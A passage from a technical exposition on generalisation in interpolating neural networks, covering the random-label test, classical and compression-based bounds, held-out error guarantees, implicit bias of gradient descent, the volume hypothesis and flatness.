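- No interpolation method can guarantee good predictions on all these sources with fewer than about W² examples, up to logarithmic factors.
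- Any interpolator with at most W weights has a test error below ε once the number of examples exceeds a constant times W²/ε², again up to logarithmic factors.

For W = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the second bound is 100 million examples before constants and logarithms. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find such small interpolators, and for some sources the required number of examples grows exponentially with d. Yu and colleagues also describe an efficient method that predicts well given enough data. It uses up to about N²d weights, and on CIFAR-10 it has lower test accuracy than a network trained by gradient descent.

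### A bad interpolator that training reaches

Gradient descent can also end at an interpolator that generalises poorly if it starts from bad initial weights. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such a starting point from the training images without using their true labels. They made several copies of each image, blanked out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on this set until it fitted the random labels, then continued training on the original images with the true labels.

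ResNet18, a standard image classifier, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the second stage of all five runs. Its test accuracy averaged 56.0%, compared with 84.8% for the same network trained from an ordinary random start. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower for some networks.

In the second stage, the weights moved a distance equal to only 21% of their final size from the hostile start, compared with 95% from a random start. Liu and colleagues interpret this to mean that training changed the bad network only enough to fit the new labels. Data augmentation, a weight penalty or momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) on its own undid most of the damage from the hostile start.

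Nobody would normally train a network this way, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces bad networks. But the good and bad networks had the same architecture, training data, training method and training error, so these facts together do not determine test error.

### The random-label test

Zhang and colleagues designed a test that can rule out explanations of why networks predict well. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one chosen at random from the ten classes, then trained the same networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could memorise them. Because those labels had no connection with the images, accuracy on new images should be about 10%.

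The table gives their results without data augmentation or a weight penalty. All three networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
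| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The Inception network fitted the 50,000 training images perfectly with both true and random labels. Its generalisation gap was 14.25 percentage points with true labels and 90.22 with random ones.

The result also nearly held on ImageNet, a much larger data set with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, with a test accuracy of 0.11%. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and they think some tuning might have brought the fit to 100%. With true labels and no regularisation, the network reached 99.53% accuracy on the training images and 59.80% on the test images.

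Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and started fitting them sooner than real images with random labels. The researchers suggest that random images lie further apart than real images of the same class, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

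Any explanation of the small gap must therefore rely on something that differs between the two runs. The architecture, the number of weights, the images, the training method and the training error are all the same. If these facts alone implied a gap below 20 points, they would also imply it for random labels, where the gap is 90. Anyone can repeat the test on their own network and data with little more than a second training run.

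### Why the classical bounds become empty

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit coin tosses. Take n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a class of functions h that output 1 or −1. Toss a fair coin for each input to get signs σ₁, …, σₙ, find the function that agrees with the signs best, and average over the tosses:

R = E[ maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A class that can match every pattern of signs has R = 1. If the class contains only the two constant functions, R is the average absolute value of the mean of n random signs, which is about 0.0036 for n = 50,000.

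Kawaguchi and colleagues write out the standard bound, which for yes-or-no classifiers comes to the following. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, every function in the class has

Test(h) − Train(h) ≤ R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where R is now also an average over samples. For the constant functions, with δ = 0.05, this limits the gap to 0.009, although their training error may be close to 50%. The networks in the random-label test can fit random labels almost perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues expect R to be close to 1. (Their test has ten classes, but they point out that the same holds for related two-class problems.) The bound then limits the gap to about 1, which is true of any classifier.

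VC dimension leads to the same result. A theorem by Yun and colleagues shows that a network with two hidden layers of 448 units can fit any labelling of 50,000 distinct inputs. The fully connected network in the table has three layers of 512 units, so its VC dimension is at least 50,000. For an error of 10%, the classical guarantee then requires at least 500,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, which is ten times as many as CIFAR-10 provides.

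Uniform stability concerns the training method instead of the class. A method has uniform stability β if replacing one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than β, whatever the training set. For losses between 0 and 1, Kawaguchi and colleagues give the bound

Test − Train ≤ 2β + (4nβ + 1) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 0.1 only if β is below about 0.00009. Training on random labels shows that β is much larger. A network that fits random labels gets every training image right, but only one in ten of the images it was not trained on. Removing an image from the training set therefore usually changes the loss on that image from 0 to 1. Since β is a worst case over all training sets, including randomly labelled ones, the same β applies when the labels are true.

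Weaker notions of stability, which take the data into account, avoid this problem, though Zhang and colleagues note that they have been difficult to use. In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, Katende (2026) tracks how much replacing one training example changes the predictions during training, and shows that a small change implies a small generalisation gap. Katende also sketches an argument that some linear interpolators predict well on average even though replacing one example can substantially change certain predictions. If the argument is right, stability explains only some cases of good prediction.

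An empty bound is not evidence of bad predictions, because each of these theorems shows only that the gap is small if the class is simple or the method is stable. None shows that the gap is large otherwise. Kawaguchi and colleagues add that the gap depends only on the source, the sample and the function that training returned, not on the other functions the network could have computed.

### Bounds based on the size of the weights

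One way to keep the classical approach is to consider only networks with small weights. Peter Bartlett proved in 1998 that, for networks of sigmoidal units, limiting the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering each unit gives a bound on the gap that does not depend on the number of units. According to Zhang and colleagues, this bound does not apply to their ReLU networks, and later versions with other measures of size do not seem to explain their results either.

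ReLU networks need a different measure because multiplying a hidden layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. Many later bounds therefore use the product of all the layers' weight sizes, and some also include how far the weights are from their starting values.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured these quantities as the training set grew. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using one example per step. They stopped training when 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10, meaning that the correct class scored at least 10 more than any other class.

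Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples, but two of the leading bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error to about 37% of its previous value but made these bounds almost five times as large. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger, so this trend depends on the training settings.

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, which requires the gap to be small for every function in a class at once. Bounds from VC dimension and Rademacher complexity rely on uniform convergence. Removing functions that training never returns can improve these bounds, but the following example shows that even this may not be enough.

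1. **The data.** Each input has a few informative coordinates, which point one way for label 1 and the opposite way for label −1. It also has a very large number D of coordinates that contain only random noise.
2. **The classifier.** One gradient step from zero gives a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The informative coordinates then contribute 4 to the correct side of the score on every input.
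3. **New inputs.** A new input's noise is almost perpendicular to the sum of the old noise. If D is 1,000 times the number of examples, the noise contributes only about 1 in either direction, and the classifier gets fewer than one new input in 10,000 wrong.
4. **Training inputs.** Each training input's own noise is part of the sum, so it contributes a further 32 to the correct side.
5. **A bad data set.** Reverse the noise in every training input and keep the labels. The score on the correct side is now about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong.

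The noise is symmetric, so the reversed data set is exactly as likely to occur as the original. On nearly every data set, a uniform bound must hold for all the classifiers that training returns from such data sets. It must therefore cover some classifier on the reversed version of its own training set, where its error is 100% even though its test error is close to zero. The bound therefore cannot be much smaller than 1, even though every classifier in the class predicts well.

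Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, the network misclassified all the new points. They conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training points.

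The "may" in Nagarajan and Kolter's title is appropriate because their proofs cover only specially designed examples and bounds that limit the generalisation gap in both directions. They also note that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

Label noise also limits how small a bound on the gap can be. An interpolator has zero training error, but if even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of new cases, the interpolator's test error is at least 10%. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that no bound on its gap can then fall below 0.1, however much data there is. They call such bounds vacuous, which seems too strong when the noise is low, because a bound of 0.12 would still show that the interpolator's test error is within 0.02 of the best possible.

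### Bounds based on the function found

Wilson replies that the right tools already existed, namely bounds that depend on the particular function training returns. The argument for the simplest bound starts with a single function chosen before any data arrive. The probability that its test error exceeds its error on n examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).

Training chooses its function after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for many functions at once. To achieve this, give each function h a share P(h) before seeing the data, with shares that add up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δP(h). Solving e^(−2nt²) = δP(h) for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the functions satisfy

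Test(h) ≤ Train(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

A class can therefore be any size, as long as the function found has a large enough share. One way to assign the shares is to choose a code for describing functions and give larger shares to functions with shorter descriptions. If h has a description of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the last term accounts for encoding the description's length.

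Take n = 50,000, as in CIFAR-10, and δ = 0.05. Suppose that a network fits the true labels perfectly and has a description of 5,000 bits. Then

√[(3,466 + 17 + 3)/100,000] ≈ 0.19

so its test error is at most 19% with 95% confidence. A network that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs a much longer description, because anyone who has the network and the images can recover the labels. Storing the labels takes 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits, and the bound becomes

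√[(115,129 + 24 + 3)/100,000] ≈ 1.07

No other code would give most random labellings a short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than labellings. The bound can therefore differ between the two runs even when the architecture and the training error are the same.

A useful bound requires compressing the network a great deal. Stored at 32 bits per weight, the Inception network takes 52.8 million bits, which gives a bound of about 19. The bound falls below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

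PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln(1/P(h)) with a smaller term by describing a range of good networks instead of a single one. This term measures how far a distribution Q over networks departs from a distribution P chosen in advance. Suppose P spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1, and any value within an interval of length 0.2 works equally well. Specifying the interval takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, compared with 32 bits for an exact value.

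Wilson reports that in 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used such methods to show that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of weights had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Earlier, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had obtained PAC-Bayes bounds that were informative for networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits and uninformative for networks trained on a noisy version, as the random-label test requires.

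Researchers have now also derived informative bounds for language models with billions of weights. They had to adapt the method because the loss −ln p has no upper limit and the words in a text are not independent. According to Wilson, some recent bounds become tighter as models grow, because larger models can take up less memory after training and compression than smaller ones. He considers it an open question why larger models can be compressed to a smaller size.

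Nagarajan and Kolter's example limits what such bounds can explain. In their settings, even PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous for the trained classifier. Setting its noise weights to zero gives a simpler classifier with a good bound, but they prove that in this example the bound cannot be extended to the original. A compression bound therefore applies to the compressed network, and anyone who wants the guarantee would need to use that network.

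Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more general objection. The length of a description depends on the code, so compression bounds are small only if the functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the code chosen beforehand. The theorem does not show that this holds for real data; it has to be assumed. This is a valid objection to explanations of why networks predict well, but it does not weaken the guarantee for a particular network. Once someone has found a short description of that network in a code fixed in advance, the bound holds regardless of why the description is short.

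### What held-out data can certify

An easier check, sufficient for most purposes, is to set some labelled examples aside before training and measure the finished network's error on them. The network does not depend on these examples, so it counts as a single function chosen in advance, with P(h) = 1. With 10,000 held-out examples, its test error exceeds the measured error by at most 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, the VC dimension or the stability of training.

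The Inception network got 14.25% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images wrong. If nobody used those images to choose the network, its error rate on new images from the same distribution is at most about 15.5%. This is a tighter bound than the 19% that the compression bound gives for a network with a 5,000-bit description. Testing on held-out data also identifies the networks in this section that fit their training data perfectly but generalise badly. The network trained on random labels has a held-out error of 90%, the one trained from an adversarial initialisation has 44%, and the ones that Yu and colleagues construct would have about 49% or more.

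People often use held-out examples to choose between several networks, and the chosen one may look better than it is. Giving each of k candidates an equal share P(h) = 1/k corrects for this. With 10,000 held-out examples, the margin is only 3.9 points even for a trillion candidates. Kawaguchi and colleagues use a more general formula, which gives a margin of less than 8 points in this case. They stress that if each choice depends on earlier held-out results, k must count every network the search could have reached, including those it didn't try.

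The guarantee covers only average error, so the error on a small group can still be high. If a group makes up 1% of inputs, only about 100 of the 10,000 held-out examples belong to it, and the margin for that group is about 12 percentage points. A network with low average error can also fail on whole data sets, as the reversed noise showed. The guarantee applies only to the network that was tested, so a network from a second training run with a different starting point needs its own check.

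All these calculations assume that new cases come independently from the same source as the held-out examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as a substantial assumption that nature is uniform. Suppose a network is wrong on 2% of daylight photographs and 32% of night photographs. If 90% of the photographs show daylight scenes and 10% show night scenes, its average error is 5%. If half of the photographs later show night scenes, the error rises to 17%, although the network has not changed.

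The old held-out error still limits the new error if the correct labels stay the same and no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as before. The new error is then at most k times the old one. In the example, night scenes become five times as common, so the error could not exceed 25%. If the new source produces inputs that the old one never did, no such k exists, so the old error sets no limit on the new one. The network then needs a fresh test on labelled examples from the new source, and 1,000 examples are enough for a margin of about 4 percentage points.

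## How to find out which of the perfect fits training selects

Held-out examples show how well a trained network predicts, but not why training returned that network instead of an interpolator that predicts badly. The usual explanation is implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to select some interpolators over others even though the loss does not favour them. Other researchers attribute the result to the architecture, which might make most interpolators predict well whatever method finds them. For linear models, we can work out exactly which interpolator gradient descent selects.

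### Linear regression and the smallest norm

In a linear model that outputs w·x and has more weights than training examples, the gradient of the squared error (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² is 2(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which is a multiple of the input xᵢ. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain such a combination.

Suppose training converges to an interpolator w*, and let w be any other interpolator. The two give the same output on every training input, so their difference v = w − w* is perpendicular to every xᵢ. It is then also perpendicular to w*, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

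|w|² = |w*|² + |v|²

So w* has the smallest norm (length) of all the interpolators, although nothing in the training error rewards small weights.

The model fits a single example with input (1, 1) and label 2 whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2, so the weights (1, 1) and (100, −98) both have zero training error. For a new input (1, 0), they predict 1 and 100. Each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so gradient descent from zero with a step size of 0.1 moves to (0.4, 0.4), then to (0.64, 0.64), and approaches (1, 1). This interpolator has a norm of 1.41, compared with 140 for (100, −98).

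The starting point matters because the steps never change w₁ − w₂. From (99, −99), the same procedure ends at (100, −98). In general, it ends at the interpolator closest to where it started. The networks of Liu and colleagues similarly stayed close to their adversarial starting weights.

### Classification and the largest margin

Cross-entropy loss has no minimum at finite weights, but the direction of the weights can converge. According to *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021), gradient descent favours smaller weights under squared loss and large margins under logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

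Two examples are enough to see this happen. Put a "yes" at (1, 0) and a "no" at (0, −2), and let the classifier answer yes when w·x is positive. Once both examples are well on the right side, the logistic loss is close to e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂). Gradient descent on this expression, from zero and with very small steps, gives

w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t)

after a training time t. The ratio w₁/w₂ is 0.86 at t = 1, 1.54 at t = 100 and 1.82 at t = 1,000,000, and it approaches 2. At a ratio of 2, the boundary is 0.89 away from both examples, and turning it either way would bring it closer to one of them.

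The classifier gets both examples right from the first step, but at t = 1 its boundary is only 0.65 from the "yes" example. Nearly all movement towards the largest margin happens slowly, after training error has reached zero. A run that stops as soon as it fits the data may therefore have a margin well below the maximum.

### What a small norm is worth

Which perfect fit has the smallest norm depends on how we scale the inputs. If we measure the second input in units a third as large, its value in the single example becomes 3 instead of 1. The condition is then w₁ + 3w₂ = 2, and gradient descent from zero ends at (0.2, 0.6). For a new case with 1 in the first input and 0 in the second, the model now predicts 0.2 instead of 1. The norm has fallen from 1.41 to 0.63, but this is no reason to trust the new prediction more.

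Zhang and colleagues found that the smallest-norm interpolator on MNIST had a norm of about 220. Better preprocessing of the images raised the norm to about 390 and halved the test error. A smaller norm therefore does not imply better prediction when interpolators use different features. Even with fixed features, a smaller norm helps only if the true rule has small weights in those features.

Theorems about implicit bias are harder to apply to networks with several layers. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) notes that many of these theorems assume convergence instead of proving it, and that most cover only one architecture. A theorem about one architecture therefore gives little information about another.

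### Guess and check

In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed that implicit bias is only a secondary effect. Their volume hypothesis is that good interpolators occupy much more of weight space than bad ones, so almost any method that fits the data would probably find a good one.

A direct test is guess and check, which draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits every training example, and repeats until it does. This produces a random interpolator without using gradients.

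In the linear example above, guess and check does badly. If both weights are drawn uniformly between −100 and 100, the interpolators' values of w₁ are spread evenly from −98 to 100, and only about 1% of them lie within 1 of the value that gradient descent finds. The outcome could differ in a nonlinear network, because many weight settings may compute the same function.

Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found by guess and check predicted about as well as trained networks with a similar loss. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attribute this result to unsuitable starting weights. They collected 2,000 small convolutional networks from each method, all correctly classifying the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, gradient training averaged 83.6% test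 accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, gradient training averaged 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

The scale of the weights explains the difference. In these ReLU networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number scales the outputs but does not change which class has the higher score, so scale does not affect guess and check. It does affect gradient training, because large starting weights give large outputs. As soon as the network classifies the examples correctly, its loss and gradient are tiny, and training almost stops before the margin has grown. The earlier comparison was in effect between random networks and networks whose training had ended too soon.

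Peleg and Hein also varied network size. Extra width improved gradient training but left guess and check mostly unchanged, so they attribute the benefit to the optimiser. Extra depth made both methods worse, which they attribute to the architecture, though they do not claim that depth is always harmful.

The guess-and-check experiments used at most 32 training examples. A rule that labels at random fits 16 yes-or-no labels about once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion. With 600 examples and ten classes, it would need about 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts, so guess and check cannot show what happens with more data.

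### Estimating how many fits are good

Methods from statistical physics can estimate the volume of good interpolators without having to find them by chance. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one such method to a small network that had to separate points on spirals. At zero training error, the most common weight settings had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

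Entao Yang and colleagues (2026) used another such method on larger training sets and called their result the "high-entropy advantage". In many of their models, the most common settings with low training loss predicted at least as well as carefully trained networks. In one case, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

These results seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the amount of data explains the conflict, and test training sets of intermediate size. They use convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, so that every architecture has a finite number of weight settings to count.

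They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which walks through the weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a combination it estimates to be rarer, and often rejects a move to a more common one. Each visit raises the estimate for that combination by a small factor. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly right, and the algorithm repeats this with a smaller factor. The largest run took 645 hours.

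The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The left number in each cell is the most common accuracy among all interpolators, and the right number is the average for gradient descent on the whole training set.

| Data set and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
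| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. In every row, the advantage of gradient descent is smaller at 600 examples than at 30, falling from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points for the base network on MNIST. But the decline is not steady. For the deeper network on MNIST, the advantage rises from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. With small batches instead of the whole training set, three of the six gaps grow slightly over the same range.

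The MNIST results look less favourable to the volume hypothesis when measured by the ratio of errors instead of the gap in accuracy. With 30 examples, a typical interpolator of the base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the network from gradient descent, and with 600 examples it makes 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%, so part of the gap's decline on MNIST may come from the choice of measure.

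Pakman and colleagues also found that the interpolators' accuracies clustered more tightly as data accumulated, although gradient descent kept an advantage of 5 to 14 points even at 600 examples. They conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They acknowledge that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones.

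### Simplicity bias

The volume hypothesis cannot hold for every data set, because if the labels are random, no interpolator can predict new ones, whatever the architecture. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. They cite Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019), who found that some functions are many orders of magnitude more probable than others, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its description becomes more complex. This bias helps only when the true rule is simple in the same sense.

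Gradient training shows a simplicity bias too. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's information about the correct label is also provided by a linear classifier's answer, and tracked this share during training. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the share was 80% when the network had caught up with the best linear classifier. It would have been 31% for a random classifier with the same accuracy as the linear one.

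The networks then learned more complex functions, but they kept what they had in common with the linear classifier even after they fitted every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to stochastic gradient descent from ordinary starting weights. However, they did not compare the trained networks with random interpolators, so their experiments do not separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the architecture.

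### When the true rule fits in a small network

Redundant weights can produce a simplicity bias even without training. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove this for networks in which each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. They assume that a narrow teacher network computes every label correctly, and ask how often a wider student network with random weights computes the same function.

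Suppose the teacher has 3 hidden units and the student has 1,000, and both have 10 inputs, one output and no biases. The student matches the teacher on every input if three of its hidden units copy the teacher's 33 weights and the other 997 have an output weight of zero. The input weights of those 997 units can be anything, so only 1,030 of the student's 11,000 weights have to take particular values. The probability p of drawing a student that matches the teacher is therefore at least Q⁻¹⁰³⁰. A function that needed all 1,000 units would typically have a far smaller probability.

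On average, guess and check needs at most 1/p draws, since a copy of the teacher always fits the data. It is therefore in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions that does not depend on the data, like the lists behind the bounds in the previous section. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a random interpolator has a test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of examples exceeds

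[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε

With Q = 16, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 28,700 examples. The standard bound for all 16¹¹⁰⁰⁰ possible students would require about 305,000.

The bound requires the teacher to exist, even if nobody can find it. For the bound to match ResNet18's roughly 30% error on ImageNet, there would have to be a teacher with one eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet18 and about 241,000 weights. Buzaglo and colleagues say they cannot check this directly, since training may fail to find such a small network even if it exists.

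When weights are continuous, the probability that a student exactly copies the teacher is zero, so the proof needs students that behave almost like the teacher. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) constructs such students for deep ReLU networks.

1. They let the copied weights vary within a small range around the teacher's values, chosen so that the outputs hardly change.
2. They give each extra unit a strongly negative bias and small weights from the copied units. Its ReLU then outputs zero, so the weights that lead out of it can take any allowed value.
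3. They compare the volume of these good students with the volume of bad ones that still fit the data. A student that is wrong on a fraction t of new inputs fits n examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so the good students dominate when n is large enough.

An output counts as wrong here if it is further than a tolerance τ from the true output. If a network of width w and depth d comes within τ/2 of the true rule everywhere, then a random interpolator of width W and depth D, fitted to n examples, is wrong on at most about wdWD/n of new inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, lowering this bound to 10% takes on the order of three million examples, which is fewer than the interpolator's roughly nine million weights.

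This theorem turns an approximation result into a prediction result. For functions with a finite Barron norm (in a version suited to ReLU units) and p inputs, Madhow and Wang obtain a mean squared error that falls as n^(−(p + 3)/(2p + 3)), up to logarithms. The exponent's magnitude stays above one half for every p, though the constants may depend on p. The theorem also holds with some corrupted labels, but they weaken the guarantee more as the student's width grows. It applies only to random interpolators, which nobody can draw at this scale, and Madhow and Wang call the learning rule unrealistic.

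With exact real numbers, the test error can reach zero. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) assumes noiseless numerical labels from a teacher and a smooth activation function such as tanh. Each training example gives an equation that removes one dimension from the set of interpolators, until almost all the remaining interpolators match the teacher on every input. With biases included, networks of the sizes above need at most 1,035 training examples. This is far fewer than 28,700 because a real number has unlimited digits and so can carry much more information than a yes-or-no label. At finite precision, Yoshida and colleagues guarantee only that the error is small with high probability.

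### When good interpolators are rare

A linear classifier has no redundancy of this kind, because each direction of the weights gives a different decision boundary. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) study such classifiers on n examples from two clusters in d dimensions, where n/d is small and the distance between the clusters stays fixed as d grows. They prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of the interpolators have nearly the same test error, and that this error is high.

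For instance, take 300 examples in 3,000 dimensions, with each cluster's centre one standard deviation from the midpoint. If we knew the right direction, the error would be 16%. Chen and El Alaoui's equations give an error of about 47% for a typical interpolator. One gradient step from zero, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, produces a classifier that has an error of about 38% and usually also fits all 300 examples.

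Classifiers this good are rare because nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to the right one. An error of 38% requires a cosine of about 0.3 with the right direction, and fewer than one direction in 10⁶⁰ has a cosine that large. Requiring a classifier to fit 300 examples improves these odds, but classifiers this good remain rare. In Chen and El Alaoui's simulations with d = 3,000, gradient descent beat the typical interpolator at every ratio n/d tested, up to 1, but its advantage shrank as the ratio grew.

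Ryan Theisen, Jason Klusowski and Michael Mahoney (2021) had earlier concluded that good linear classifiers are abundant, but Chen and El Alaoui point out that their analysis relies on a condition that holds only if the clusters move apart as the dimension grows. The distance between clusters greatly affects the error. With a cosine of 0.3, the error is 38% when the centres are one standard deviation from the midpoint and 0.13% when they are ten standard deviations from it.

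The two results also assume different numbers of examples. Chen and El Alaoui have fewer than d examples from which to learn the right direction, which consists of d numbers. In the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, the examples outnumber the weights that a student must match, and each additional example rules out more of the bad students. Both results can therefore be true. Random interpolators predict well when there is plenty of data relative to the complexity of the true rule in that architecture, and otherwise the choice of method can matter a lot.

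*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the shape of the network also matters. Its model learns a matrix as a product of several weight matrices, from measurements that do not fully determine it. The true matrix has low rank. In a matrix of rank one, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row, so if three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are 1, 2 and 2, with the twos at opposite corners, the fourth must be 4.

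In a product of two wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many small random terms, and the entries behave almost like independent normal variables, so knowing three of them barely helps predict the fourth. Alexander and colleagues prove that, as width grows, guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This is compatible with Buzaglo and colleagues' result because their bound requires more examples as the student gets wider, while the number of measurements here stays fixed.

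Depth has the opposite effect. If every factor stretched the same direction twice as much as any other, ten factors would stretch it 1,024 times as much, and the product would be close to rank one. Random factors produce a similar imbalance, so a deep random product that fits the three known entries will probably have a fourth entry near 4. When the true matrix has rank one, the failure probability of guess and check falls at least as fast as 1/depth.

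Experiments with 5-by-5 matrices and 15 measurements were consistent with both theorems, while gradient descent did well at every width and depth tested with linear and tanh activations. The width theorem does not cover ReLU networks, and the depth theorem covers only linear activations and a special scaling of the random weights. Alexander and colleagues suspect that other factors explain why guess and check did worse with depth in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

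### Flatness

Researchers have long suspected that training also tends to end in flat regions of the training loss and that flat interpolators predict better. They usually measure flatness by sharpness, the loss's curvature in its most curved direction. Near a minimum with curvature c, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc, so gradient descent can settle there only if c is below 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, it cannot settle at a minimum with a sharpness above 20.

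Sharpness depends on a network's weights, not just on the function they compute. Suppose a model outputs w₁w₂x and has to output 1 at x = 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has a sharpness of 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Large steps would rule out (10, 0.1) without changing the model's predictions. Any link between flatness and prediction must therefore depend on how the network and its training distribute size across the weights.

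In *Flatland* (2026), Galli, Fox and colleagues trained image classifiers on 5,000 images with the largest steps that still allowed gradient descent to converge. With squared loss and K classes, some runs quickly became as flat as possible, reaching a sharpness of 2/K, which Galli and colleagues prove is the minimum. These runs then made little progress for many iterations. According to a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), their accuracy stayed close to random guessing because the gradients in the hidden layers had become very small.

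Other runs stayed in slightly sharper regions and often reached low training loss and high test accuracy. When Galli and colleagues kept the step size below K, the stuck runs succeeded too. The researchers also note that a training method designed to avoid sharp minima has improved prediction on many tasks, so flatter minima may still be better on average. Because the stuck runs never fitted the training data, they show the risk of minimising sharpness for its own sake more than they show how flat and sharp interpolators compare.

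## How to choose the regularisation

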